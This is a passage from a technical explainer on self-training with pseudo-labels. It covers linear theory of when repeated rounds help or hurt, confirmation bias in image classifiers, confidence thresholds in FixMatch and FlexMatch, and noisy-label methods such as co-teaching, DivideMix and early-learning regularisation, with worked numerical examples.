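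The U-shape requires the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. If $s = 1$, signal and noise fade at the same rate, and either every round helps or every round hurts. With twice as many features as examples, every round helps when $r^2 < 2\sigma^2$. But the error then falls towards that of a model that always predicts zero, so self-training works best here by erasing everything the first model learned.

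Real data have many directions of different strengths. Each round, the model keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ of its weight along a direction with variance $\lambda$. With $\tau = 1$, five rounds leave 82% of the weight at $\lambda = 25$, 24% at $\lambda = 3$ and 3% at $\lambda = 1$. Self-training therefore removes real signal along weak directions as well as noise. Correct and incorrect weights along the same direction shrink at the same rate, so a mistake in the first model along a strong direction would last as long as the true signal. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the noise is random and spread thinly over all directions, so very little of it lies along the strong ones.

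### Simulations and an image classifier

In simulations with 500 examples per round, the average error over ten runs closely matched the formulas. The U-shape also appeared with less tidy data, where the variance declined gradually from one feature to the next and the true weights were on the first ten features.

Wu and colleagues also compared self-training with ridge regression, the usual remedy for noisy fits, which shrinks the weights using a single penalty. When the signal direction was strong enough, the best round of self-training beat the best ridge penalty. They did not prove a theorem for this comparison.

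They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs after corrupting 40% of the labels at random. In each later round, they trained a new network from scratch on fresh photographs labelled by the previous network. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. With 80% of the labels corrupted, test error fell in all four rounds, as the theory predicts for noisier labels.

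The rise at 40% noise is only 1.4 points and doesn't show that lost signal was the cause. An image classifier can also get worse by reinforcing its own mistakes, an effect the linear theory leaves out.

### Finding the best round without clean labels

An engineer who knows the curve is U-shaped still has to find the bottom, usually without a clean test set. Wu and colleagues use the original noisy labels for this. Simply comparing the current model's predictions with those labels would be too optimistic, because the first model fitted the same labels, noise included. Their method, iterated generalised cross-validation, corrects each error before squaring it:

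$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta_t\big) + M_t\big(y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta_0\big)\Big]^2$$

The first bracket is the current model's error on example $i$, and the second is the first model's error on it. The multiplier $M_t$ is larger when the predictions depend more on the examples' own labels. The engineer computes this average for each round and picks the one where it is smallest. Wu and colleagues prove that, as the dataset and the number of features grow together, the average approaches the true test error plus $\sigma^2$, which is the same in every round and so doesn't affect the choice. In simulations, the method picked the round with the lowest test error.

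The method assumes the labels are right on average. If the original labeller consistently mistook planes over the sea for ships, a model that reproduced this mistake would score better.

Keeping the old labels in the training targets can remove the U-shape. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses a version that refits the same inputs in every round to a mixture of the previous targets and the model's predictions. With the best mixing weight in each round, the test error never rises.

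Sometimes the original data are gone and only the trained model remains. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, train a student on new inputs labelled by the teacher, and find that the student can be substantially worse than the teacher. They combine the two models' predictions, with weight $1-\xi$ on the teacher and $\xi$ on the student. With the best $\xi$, the combination beats the teacher for almost every choice of ridge penalties. The best $\xi$ can be negative, which moves the prediction away from the student's. Dang and colleagues show that the best $\xi$ cannot be estimated from the teacher's predictions on unlabelled inputs, so a small set of true labels is needed.

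### A linear classifier on two clusters

In regression, predictions get worse when the weights shrink too far. A classifier may be unaffected, because it uses only the sign of the weighted sum, and halving every weight leaves the sign unchanged. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) analyses the classification case.

The data form two round Gaussian clusters, one per class, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The first model learns from labelled examples. Each later model learns only from a new batch labelled by the previous model, with a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pulls the weights towards zero. Takahashi derives the main results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. The method is not fully rigorous, so Takahashi presents the results as predictions rather than theorems, but they agree well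 with simulations.

The best way to self-train depends on how many rounds are available. With only a few, each round should change the model a lot. Nearly hard labels work best, and discarding low-confidence examples greatly reduces the error, especially if the first classifier is poor and the batches are large. With many rounds, small updates work better, which requires soft labels and a weak penalty, and discarding low-confidence examples makes little difference.

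Small updates work well because they add much more signal than noise. A student trained on soft labels with no penalty would reproduce its teacher. A small penalty moves it slightly, adding signal proportional to $\lambda$ and noise with variance proportional to $\lambda^2$. If $\lambda = 0.01$, then ignoring constants, a hundred rounds add a signal of about 1 but a noise variance of only about 0.01.

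Let $M$ be the squared cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the cluster centres, so that $M = 1$ is the best possible direction. For a squared loss and very small $\lambda$, Takahashi obtains

$$M_t = \frac{1}{1 + (1/M_0 - 1)\,e^{-\lambda t/k}}$$

where $k$ depends on the spread of the clusters, the batch size and the class balance. A classifier that starts at $M_0 = 0.2$ reaches 0.65 when $\lambda t = 2k$ and 0.97 when $\lambda t = 5k$. The direction keeps improving, so this curve has no U-shape. If the two classes are equally common, self-training ends up almost as accurate as training on true labels for the same number of examples.

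The formula holds only when each batch contains more examples than there are dimensions. Takahashi's calculations for the more common logistic loss also give very poor results when the batches are too small. Wu and colleagues study the case with fewer examples than dimensions, in which every batch misses some dimensions and every round loses signal.

### Unequal classes

Accuracy can fall again after too many rounds when one class is more common than the other. The classifier adds a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum, which lets it favour the larger class. The penalty shrinks the weights but not the bias. After enough rounds, the bias outweighs the weighted sum and every input gets the same label, even though the weights point in almost exactly the right direction.

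The best $\lambda$ is then extremely small, which effectively stops the process before the direction has finished improving. Even with a split of 49.5% to 50.5%, no number of rounds fully closes the gap to training on true labels.

Takahashi proposes two changes that nearly close the gap, even with a split of 20% to 80%. One gradually hardens the soft labels, which counteracts the shrinking of the weights. The other keeps the first model's bias throughout, so the labelled sample has to be large enough to get the bias roughly right. These results show the best that self-training could achieve, because Takahashi tunes the penalty and the rate of hardening to minimise the true final error, which an engineer without labels couldn't do.

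Takahashi's classifier also gets new data in every round. Reusing the same data may make early stopping necessary again. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) recommends early stopping for repeated self-distillation on clusters with noisy labels. It finds that self-distillation helps mainly because hard pseudo-labels remove noise, with the largest gains on medium-sized datasets.

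### Mistakes that grow

Self-training can make a real classifier increasingly confident in wrong labels for one group of examples, such as the planes over the sea, while it improves on everything else. Linear models leave out this important failure. In Wu and colleagues' regression, a projection never lengthens the weight vector, so the model can't keep reinforcing a mistake. Takahashi's classifier can, but only for both classes at once. If it starts out worse than chance, then by symmetry it moves towards exactly the wrong direction and swaps the two classes. Each class is a single round cluster, so it contains no separate group that the classifier could get wrong while improving on the rest.

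## Image classifiers that reinforce their own mistakes

Deep networks are flexible enough to reinforce their own mistakes in a way that these linear models can't. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this confirmation bias in image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their basic network, trained on 500 labelled photographs and its own predicted labels for the rest, misclassified 52% of the CIFAR-10 validation images. Two changes to the training, neither of which selects easy examples or puts them first, cut this to 14%.

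### What one wrong label does

A classifier computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$ that sum to 1. Write $y_c$ for the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

Training moves each score the opposite way, by $y_c - p_c$ times the step size.

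Suppose the network gives a photograph of a plane over the sea a 50% probability of being a ship, 40% of being a plane and 10% of being a bird. The hard pseudo-label is "ship". With a step size of 1, the ship score rises by 0.5, the plane score falls by 0.4 and the bird score falls by 0.1. Adding 0.5 to a score multiplies that class's probability by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, before the network rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

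| | Ship | Plane | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| After 1 step | 69.7% | 22.7% | 7.6% |
| After 2 steps | 79.0% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| After 3 steps | 84.0% | 11.2% | 4.8% |

This calculation doesn't use the true class, so a wrong label gains confidence exactly as fast as a right one would. The change is also hard to undo. At the start, one step on the correct label would have raised "plane" from 40% to 65%. After three steps towards "ship", the same step raises "plane" only from 11% to 40%, and "ship" is still ahead at 53%.

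A real network takes much smaller steps, and each step changes its weights rather than the scores of one photograph. A step that raises the ship score for one photograph with a blue background also raises it for others with blue backgrounds. When the network next assigns pseudo-labels, it labels more planes as ships.

Soft pseudo-labels slow this down. If the target equals the current output, then $p_c - y_c = 0$ and the photograph has no effect on the scores. Arazo and colleagues use soft labels but add a loss term that penalises undecided predictions, because training can otherwise stall. In the example above, at the weight they chose, that term would raise the ship score by 0.05 per step, a tenth of the increase from the hard label.

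### Two ways to limit the damage without selecting

Arazo and colleagues first train the network on only the labelled photographs for 10 epochs. They then add all the unlabelled photographs, however unsure the network is about them. The network's output for each unlabelled photograph during one epoch becomes its soft pseudo-label in the next. Besides the term against undecided predictions, the loss has a term that discourages the network from putting everything into one class, which it tends to do early on.

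Their first addition is mixup, an existing technique that blends two random photographs and their labels in the same proportion $\delta$:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

With $\delta = 0.7$, a photograph of a plane wrongly labelled "ship" and one of a frog are blended into an image with the target 70% ship, 30% frog. The network can't fit such targets with certain predictions, so it becomes less confident overall, including in wrong labels.

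The second addition is a minimum number of true labels per batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100 photographs, a batch would otherwise contain only about one true label, so nearly all the training signal would come from the network's own guesses. Arazo and colleagues repeat the labelled photographs often enough that every batch contains at least 16.

They tested the two changes separately and together. These are the validation errors:

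| | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| Minimum of 16 true labels | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 500 labels, the network still misclassifies more than 30% of the images with either change alone. With 4,000 labels, a batch contains about nine true labels even without a minimum, so setting one makes little difference and most of the improvement comes from mixup. Raising the minimum to 64 true labels per batch increased the 500-label error to 19.40%, because the network then sees the same few labelled photographs repeatedly and learns much less from the unlabelled ones.

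Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was when it was wrong. Their measure averages $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, over all the classes and then over all the wrong predictions. With ten classes, it is 2.3 for a prediction that gives every class the same probability, and about 6.2 for one that gives 99.1% to a single class and 0.1% to each of the others. The measure rose dramatically under plain training, and mixup kept it lower. In the 500-label runs, adding the minimum to mixup more than halved the error but lowered the measure only slightly further. The minimum therefore seems to work mainly by preventing wrong predictions, while mixup also makes the remaining ones less certain.

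Plain self-training may have been worse than no self-training. A network trained only on the 500 labels had a test error of 43.6%, while plain pseudo-labelling had a validation error of 52.4%. The comparison is rough because the labels-only network also used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and extra image alterations.

The result also depends on the network, so a remedy tuned on one may fail on another. With both changes and 500 labels, a Wide ResNet, a common design for these tests, still had an error of 29.50%, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones. Light dropout cut the error to 14.14%, but heavier dropout raised it to 30.56%. With 250 labels, test error was 9.4% for the 13-layer network in the table and about 24% for two ResNets.

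With dropout and random colour changes added, Arazo and colleagues' method had a test error of 8.80% on the 13-layer network with 500 labels, an excellent result for 2019. The best competing method on the same network had an error of 24.02%. On a Wide ResNet, however, their method had an error of 14.25%, while a competing method, MixMatch, had 9.65%.

Much of the damage seems to happen early. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and finds that the bias gets worse as the number of true labels falls. Adding pseudo-labels obtained by clustering the images helped more at the start of training than later. If early mistakes do the most harm, it makes sense to begin with the labels that are most likely to be right. *PTCL* (2025), which deals with networks that change over time,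 justifies starting with easier examples on the grounds that the model labels them correctly and so expands its labelled set reliably.

### A fixed threshold

The best-known method that filters by confidence comes from Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*. For each unlabelled photograph, a training step goes as follows:

1. Flip and shift the photograph slightly at random, and run the network on the result.
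2. If the top probability is at least 0.95, take that class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the photograph for now.
3. Distort the same photograph heavily, for instance by altering its colours and blanking out a patch.
4. Train the network to give the distorted version the pseudo-label from step 2.

Step 4 makes this a consistency method of the kind Wei and colleagues analysed, because the network has to give two versions of a photograph the same label. Sohn and colleagues also include one labelled photograph for every seven unlabelled ones, and weight the average loss on each group equally. This has much the same effect as the minimum that Arazo and colleagues impose.

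The threshold produces an easy-first order on its own. Few photographs pass early in training, when the network's confidence is low for most of them, and more pass as its confidence rises. Sohn and colleagues suggest this is why they didn't need to raise the weight on the pseudo-labels gradually, as Lee had.

They varied the threshold on one set of 250 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. The middle columns describe the end of training:

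| Threshold | Photographs kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

A threshold of 0.25 filters out almost nothing, so the first row shows training with practically no selection. Test error is 1.6 percentage points higher than with the standard threshold, a real but modest loss. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removes more wrong labels without lowering the test error, though a difference of 0.2 points on a single set of labels means little.

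The last row also shows that some wrong labels pass the confidence threshold. If a calibrated network kept only predictions with at least 99% confidence, at most 1% of them would be wrong, but here 2.06% were. The network is most certain about these wrong labels, so raising the threshold further would remove many correct labels before removing them.

Another experiment by Sohn and colleagues, using only ten true labels, one per class, supports starting with easy examples. With labelled photographs chosen at random, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. They then chose the ten from different parts of a ranking of each class's photographs from most to least typical. The most typical photographs gave a median accuracy of 78%, those in the middle of the ranking gave 65%, and outliers gave 10%, which is no better than guessing. Nobody could choose photographs this way in practice, because the ranking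 came from networks trained on all the labels. The ten labels were also correct, so the experiment shows that typical examples make a good start when a person has labelled them, but not that a network can find good examples by its own confidence.

### A threshold for each class

A fixed confidence threshold favours the classes that the network learns first. Suppose the network learns ships quickly and planes slowly. Photographs of ships pass the threshold, and training on them makes the network more confident about ships, so more of them pass. Most photographs of planes never reach the threshold of 0.95, so they contribute nothing to training, even though the network has the most to learn from them.

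In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that this effect was severe when labels were scarce. After 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FixMatch reached only 56.35% accuracy because about half the classes were still poorly learned. Their method, FixMatch with a separate threshold for each class, reached 94.29% in the same number of steps.

Ideally the thresholds would depend on the network's accuracy in each class, but measuring that takes labels. Zhang and colleagues count confident predictions instead. Let $\sigma(c)$ be the number of unlabelled photographs that the network has assigned to class $c$ with a confidence above 0.95, and let $\beta(c)$ be that number divided by the largest such count for any class. The threshold is

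$$T(c) = 0.95 \times \frac{\beta(c)}{2 - \beta(c)}$$

| Confident predictions, relative to the leading class | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.11 |

With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 0.1. Under this formula, the threshold falls below 0.1 for any class with less than about 19% of the leading class's count, so every photograph the network assigns to that class passes.

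The counts are too small to be reliable at the start of training, so Zhang and colleagues divide them by the number of photographs that have never passed 0.95, for as long as that number exceeds the largest count. This keeps all the thresholds very low. If ten classes progress at the same rate, the thresholds exclude nothing until about two thirds of the photographs have passed 0.95. They call the method "curriculum pseudo labeling", but it first uses nearly every label, easy or hard, and becomes selective later. The warm-up with low thresholds improved accuracy by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on CIFAR-100.

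Here are the test errors for several datasets. Each is the lowest error at any point in training, averaged over three runs. Picking the lowest error makes both methods look better than they are.

| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% |
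| SVHN (house numbers), 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

Separate thresholds helped a lot on hard tasks with few labels, made no difference on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, and worsened results on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to unequal class sizes. Some digits appear less often than others in house numbers, so their counts stay below the largest class's count even after the network learns to classify them well. Their thresholds therefore stay low and admit wrong labels throughout training.

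The count can also mislead because it measures how often the network is confident about a class, which may not reflect how well it has learned that class. If the network labels photographs of planes over the sea as ships with 99% confidence, each one adds to the ship count and passes the ship threshold. Lowering the threshold for planes admits more photographs that the network already labels as planes, but doesn't correct the ones it mislabels as ships.

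Sohn and colleagues also tested distribution alignment, which balances the classes without changing the thresholds. It multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share of the labelled data, divided by its average share of the network's predictions. If ships make up 10% of the labelled photographs but 20% of the predictions, the method halves every ship probability before rescaling. This lowered FixMatch's error on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 49.95% to 40.14%, which suggests that much of the benefit of separate thresholds comes from balance. But Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and found balancing less effective. Adding a different balancing term to FixMatch lowered its error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels only from 7.47% to 7.16%, while FlexMatch reached 4.97%.

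Distribution alignment can correct the label of a plane mistaken for a ship when the classifier's confidence is low, but not when it is high. Suppose it halves the ship probability and doubles the plane probability, then rescales them to sum to 100%. A photograph classified as 60% ship and 40% plane becomes 27% ship and 73% plane, but one classified as 99% ship and 1% plane becomes 96% ship, which is still above the threshold.

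### Percentiles and fresh starts

Curriculum Labeling, a method by Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues, follows the easy-first idea most literally. It is the scheme mentioned earlier that loosens its cut-off in steps of 20 percentage points, and it combines this with a restart:

1. Train a network on the labelled photographs.
2. Label the whole unlabelled pool and sort it by confidence.
3. Keep the most confident 20%.
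4. Discard the network's weights and train a new network on the true labels plus the pseudo-labels from step 3.
5. Go back to step 2, keeping 40% the next time, then 60%, until the whole pool is in use.

Kage and colleagues explain that an easy example in such a scheme is one that will probably get a correct pseudo-label, and that training on it is meant to make harder examples easier to label correctly. The scheme eventually uses every photograph, so a wrong label remains unless a later network corrects it.

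Restarting with a new network is meant to help with this. A network that trains continuously keeps weights it fitted to earlier wrong labels, even after those labels have changed, while a new network learns only from the current labels. The method reached 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Its designers credit both the restarts and the ordering, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

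A restart removes the old weights but keeps the pseudo-labels. If the first 20% includes a hundred planes labelled as ships, the new network trains on them and is likely to make the same mistake. Restarts should therefore help most with scattered errors, which a new network is less likely to learn again. They also don't guarantee improvement from round to round. Wu and colleagues trained a new network from scratch in every round of the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, and the test error still rose after the second round.

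### Does the selection do the work?

Zhang and colleagues ran plain pseudo-labelling and FixMatch with the same threshold of 0.95. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 74.61% and FixMatch had 7.47%. FixMatch also used more unlabelled photographs per batch, but the main difference is that it trains on heavily distorted versions of them. Giving plain pseudo-labelling a separate threshold for each class reduced its error by less than one percentage point, to 73.74%.

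When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion in FixMatch with a slight flip and shift, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to guessing. Filtering by confidence didn't prevent the collapse. Removing either the blanked-out patch or all the other distortions raised the error from 4.84% to 6.15%, nearly as much as practically removing the confidence threshold did.

The kind of distortion also affects accuracy. With 250 labels, standard FixMatch had an average error of 5.07%. Blending pairs of images instead gave 10.99%, and virtual adversarial training, which makes the tiny deliberate alterations that Wei and colleagues used, gave 32.26% (with a threshold of 0.5). These differences are far larger than any in the threshold experiment.

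These results suggest that heavy distortion limits confirmation bias more than selection does, at least on these benchmarks. Arazo and colleagues' results also support this, since they cut the error by almost three quarters without a threshold. The evidence for restarts is weaker. Selection still helps, since results were 1.6 points worse without it, but it seems to work well only when something else is already correcting the labels.

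The expansion theorem probably explains this. Heavy distortion gives each photograph more neighbours, and correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh a wrong label. Random colour changes might turn the blue sea green and bring the misclassified planes closer to the planes over land. But if all the misclassified photographs share a feature that no distortion changes, such as the shape of a rare aircraft, they gain no correctly labelled neighbours and the error can persist.

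### Where these methods stand now

FixMatch, from 2020, and FlexMatch, from 2021, are almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. A review by Kage and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026, lists them at 95.74% and 95.81%. The highest accuracy it lists is 96.88%, and all four methods above 96% use more than one model. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, FixMatch reaches 71.5% with a tenth of the labels. CLIP and DINOv2, which learn general image features before they see any of those labels, reach 84.7% and 82.9%. The networks differ in size and design, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is large enough to suggest that good features now matter more than the choice of threshold.

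Kage and colleagues still describe easy-first selection as one of the most natural approaches, but warn that someone usually has to design the rule for what counts as easy by hand. Confidence is a doubtful rule because ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They cite a method that instead measures how little a network's prediction for an image changes from one training step to the next. Its designers found that this stability correlated with accuracy, especially late in training, while confidence did not. A network can also be consistently wrong, so stability wouldn't necessarily reveal the errors on planes over the sea.

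Heavy distortion requires knowing which changes leave the label correct. Researchers have worked out good sets of distortions for CIFAR-10 and similar collections, but Kage and colleagues warn that finding one for a new kind of data may take extensive experimentation.

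## Separating right from wrong labels by how early they are learned

A network trained on partly wrong labels usually fits the correct ones first if the errors are random. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues documented this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). Wrong labels therefore tend to have the highest loss early in training, which suggests a way to find them without checking any by hand.

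Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs. Later it memorised the wrong labels and predicted those instead.

The labels here come from sources outside the network, such as annotators or websites, so training on them isn't yet self-training. But two of the three best-known methods that exploit early learning become self-training once they start.

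### Why correct labels come first

In a ten-class dataset with 40% random label noise, about 600 of every 1,000 photographs of planes are labelled "plane", and about 44 have each of the other nine labels. As in the earlier example, each photograph raises the score of its labelled class by $1-p$ and lowers every other class's score by $p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that class.

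| Probability of "plane" | Push on the plane score from each correct label | From each wrong label | Total over 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 | +500 |
| 40% | +0.6 | −0.4 | +200 |
| 60% | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

An untrained network starts in the top row. The photographs share features such as wings, so training on the 600 correct labels strengthens the network's association between wings and "plane". The wrong labels are spread across nine different classes, and none of those classes has enough labels to outweigh "plane". The network therefore predicts "plane" for the mislabelled photographs too.

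At 60%, the shared features can't reduce the network's loss any further, so it can improve only by using details that distinguish individual photographs, such as the shape of one cloud. Each correct label still pushes with a strength of 0.4, but a plane labelled "frog" pushes towards "frog" with a strength of about 0.96. Wrong labels dominate training from here on, and a large enough network memorises them.

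Even a linear classifier can learn the correct pattern before it memorises wrong labels. Liu and colleagues prove this for two round clusters of points, where each label is replaced by a coin flip with probability $\Delta$, so about half of the replaced labels are wrong. If the clusters are tight enough and the number of dimensions is between $(1-\Delta/2)\,n$ and $n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, training first moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, and it predicts the true labels of more of the wrongly labelled examples. With enough further training, it memorises every wrong label.

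The argument depends on the wrong labels having nothing in common. If all 400 wrong labels were "ship" on images of planes over the sea, the network could learn them as early as the correct ones.

### Two stages in a small network

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network. Each example has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector $\mu$, multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other contains random noise that differs from example to example. Each label flips with a fixed probability below one half, whatever is in the patches.

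The proof needs the signal and the noise to be of comparable importance. Formally, $n \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ has to stay roughly constant, where $\text{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a patch. It also needs $d$ to exceed roughly $n^2$, along with small initial weights and small training steps. Training then goes through two stages:

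- **Stage I.** The network mainly learns the signal. By the end of this stage, it predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and its test error is close to zero.
- **Stage II.** The training loss approaches zero, which is possible only if the network fits some of the wrong labels. It does this by memorising their noise patches. Test error is now at least half the smaller of the two flip rates.

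The test examples in this theory reuse noise patches from the training set, with fresh noise added. This reuse makes memorisation more harmful than it would be on entirely new images.

Han and colleagues also show that a loss threshold of $\log 2$, about 0.69, perfectly separates correct from wrong labels at the end of Stage I. With two classes, $\log 2$ is the loss at a probability of 50%, so this result is just another way of saying that the network predicts every true class correctly at that point. Nobody can calculate when Stage I ends on real data, so Han and colleagues suggest watching accuracy on a validation set instead.

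Their simulation used 100 examples and still showed both stages with 2,000 dimensions, far fewer than the $n^2$ in the theory. They then trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on the planes and cars in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. On the mislabelled photographs, the network's agreement with the wrong labels fell at first and then rose to 100%. A tool that estimates each pixel's contribution to a prediction highlighted wings and car outlines in the early epochs and cluttered backgrounds in later ones.

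That result fits the theory well, but the experiment used two classes and flipped labels at random. Han and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover label errors that depend on the example.

### Co-teaching

The obvious way to use early learning is small-loss selection, which trains only on the examples with the lowest loss. But if a single network selects its own examples and trains on a wrong label, the loss on that label falls, so the network is more likely to select it again. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this selection bias in *Jump-teaching*, and it is much the same as confirmation bias.

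Co-teaching, a method from 2018, uses two networks to limit it. For each batch of photographs:

1. Both networks compute the loss on every photograph.
2. Each network selects the photographs with the lowest loss. With an estimated noise rate of 40%, it would select 60 out of 100.
3. Each network trains on the photographs that the other one selected.

If one network has memorised a wrong label, the other may still have a high loss on it and leave it out. Step 2 requires an estimate of the noise rate, which is often difficult to get.

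The second network may not help much. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random noise, Ji and colleagues found the exchange only slightly better than self-selection. They also found that one network's selections in different epochs overlap less than the selections of two networks trained side by side. So they used a single network and trained it on the photographs it had selected in the previous epoch. At 50% noise, this raised the accuracy of small-loss selection from 59.9% to 69.3%.

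Small-loss selection also discards useful examples, because some correctly labelled examples are hard and have a high loss. Liu and colleagues point out that the low-loss examples it keeps contribute little to training, since the network already predicts them well and their gradients are small.

### DivideMix

DivideMix, published in 2020, keeps the rejected photographs and throws away only their labels:

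1. Train two networks briefly on all the labels.
2. Compute one network's loss on every photograph, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses.
3. Keep the labels of photographs that probably belong to the low-loss curve. Treat the rest as unlabelled.
4. For each unlabelled photograph, average both networks' predictions over several altered copies and sharpen the result. This is its new soft pseudo-label.
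5. Blend the photographs and their labels with mixup, and train the other network on them.
6. Swap the networks and repeat from step 2.

Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the shares of photographs under the two curves, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the curves' heights. The probability that a photograph with loss $\ell$ belongs to the low-loss curve is

$$w(\ell) = \frac{\pi_1 N_1(\ell)}{\pi_1 N_1(\ell) + \pi_2 N_2(\ell)}$$

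Suppose the losses of 70% of the photographs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and the losses of the other 30% follow one with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.6. A photograph with a loss of 0.7 then has a 91% probability of belonging to the low-loss group, and one with a loss of 0.9 has a 29% probability. Fitting the mixture also estimates the size of each group, so nobody has to supply the noise rate.

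Sharpening in step 4 raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $T = 0.5$, a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

From step 3 onwards, this is the same kind of self-training as in the previous section. The low-loss photographs serve as the labelled set, and the networks generate labels for the rest. It can go wrong in the same ways. If a wrong label survives step 3, the networks treat it as correct and spread it to similar photographs in step 4.

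*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) lists five settings an engineer must choose for DivideMix, including the number of altered copies, the temperature $T$ and the threshold in step 3. When Ji and colleagues removed the second network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 again fell modestly, from 95.7% to 94.8% at 20% random noise and from 75.4% to 73.2% at 90%.

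### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues' own method neither removes nor replaces any labels. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the network towards its earlier predictions. Each time a photograph comes up:

1. Compute the network's current probabilities $p$.
2. Update a running average of its predictions for this photograph, $t \leftarrow \beta t + (1-\beta)\,p$.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce $-\log p_{\text{label}} + \lambda \log\big(1 - \langle p, t\rangle\big)$.

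Here $\langle p, t\rangle = \sum_c p_c t_c$, which is largest when $p$ and $t$ put their probability on the same class. The total push on the score of class $c$ is

$$y_c - p_c + \lambda\,\frac{p_c\,\big(t_c - \langle p,t\rangle\big)}{1 - \langle p,t\rangle}$$

Consider a photograph of a plane in a problem with two classes, plane and frog. The network has given it a 90% probability of being a plane for some time, so $p = t = (0.9, 0.1)$. With $\lambda = 3$, these are the pushes on the plane score:

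| Label | From the usual loss | From the added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plane" (correct) | +0.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| "Frog" (wrong) | −0.9 | +1.2 | +0.3 |

With the usual loss alone, the wrong label would affect the network nine times as strongly as the correct one. The added term reverses the wrong label's effect, so the network moves slightly further towards "plane". It also keeps the correctly labelled photograph contributing to training after the network has learned it.

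The running average $t$ is a soft pseudo-label built from the same network's earlier predictions, so this is also self-training, except that the original label still has some influence. The formula doesn't include the true class. If the network had consistently predicted "ship" early in training for a plane over the sea, the term would reinforce that prediction as strongly as a correct one.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, the method reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for plain training. A stronger version adds mixup, a second network and an average of the network's weights over time. At 80% noise, these additions together raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.6%, and mixup alone raised it to 81.4%. Arazo and colleagues also got much of their improvement from mixup.

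### When the labels are the network's own

These methods work because the labels and the network's predictions come from different sources, so one can be checked against the other. Das and colleagues, for example, retrain on the examples where the two match. A network's own pseudo-labels don't allow this check, and selecting newly generated ones by small loss only picks those the network is most confident about.

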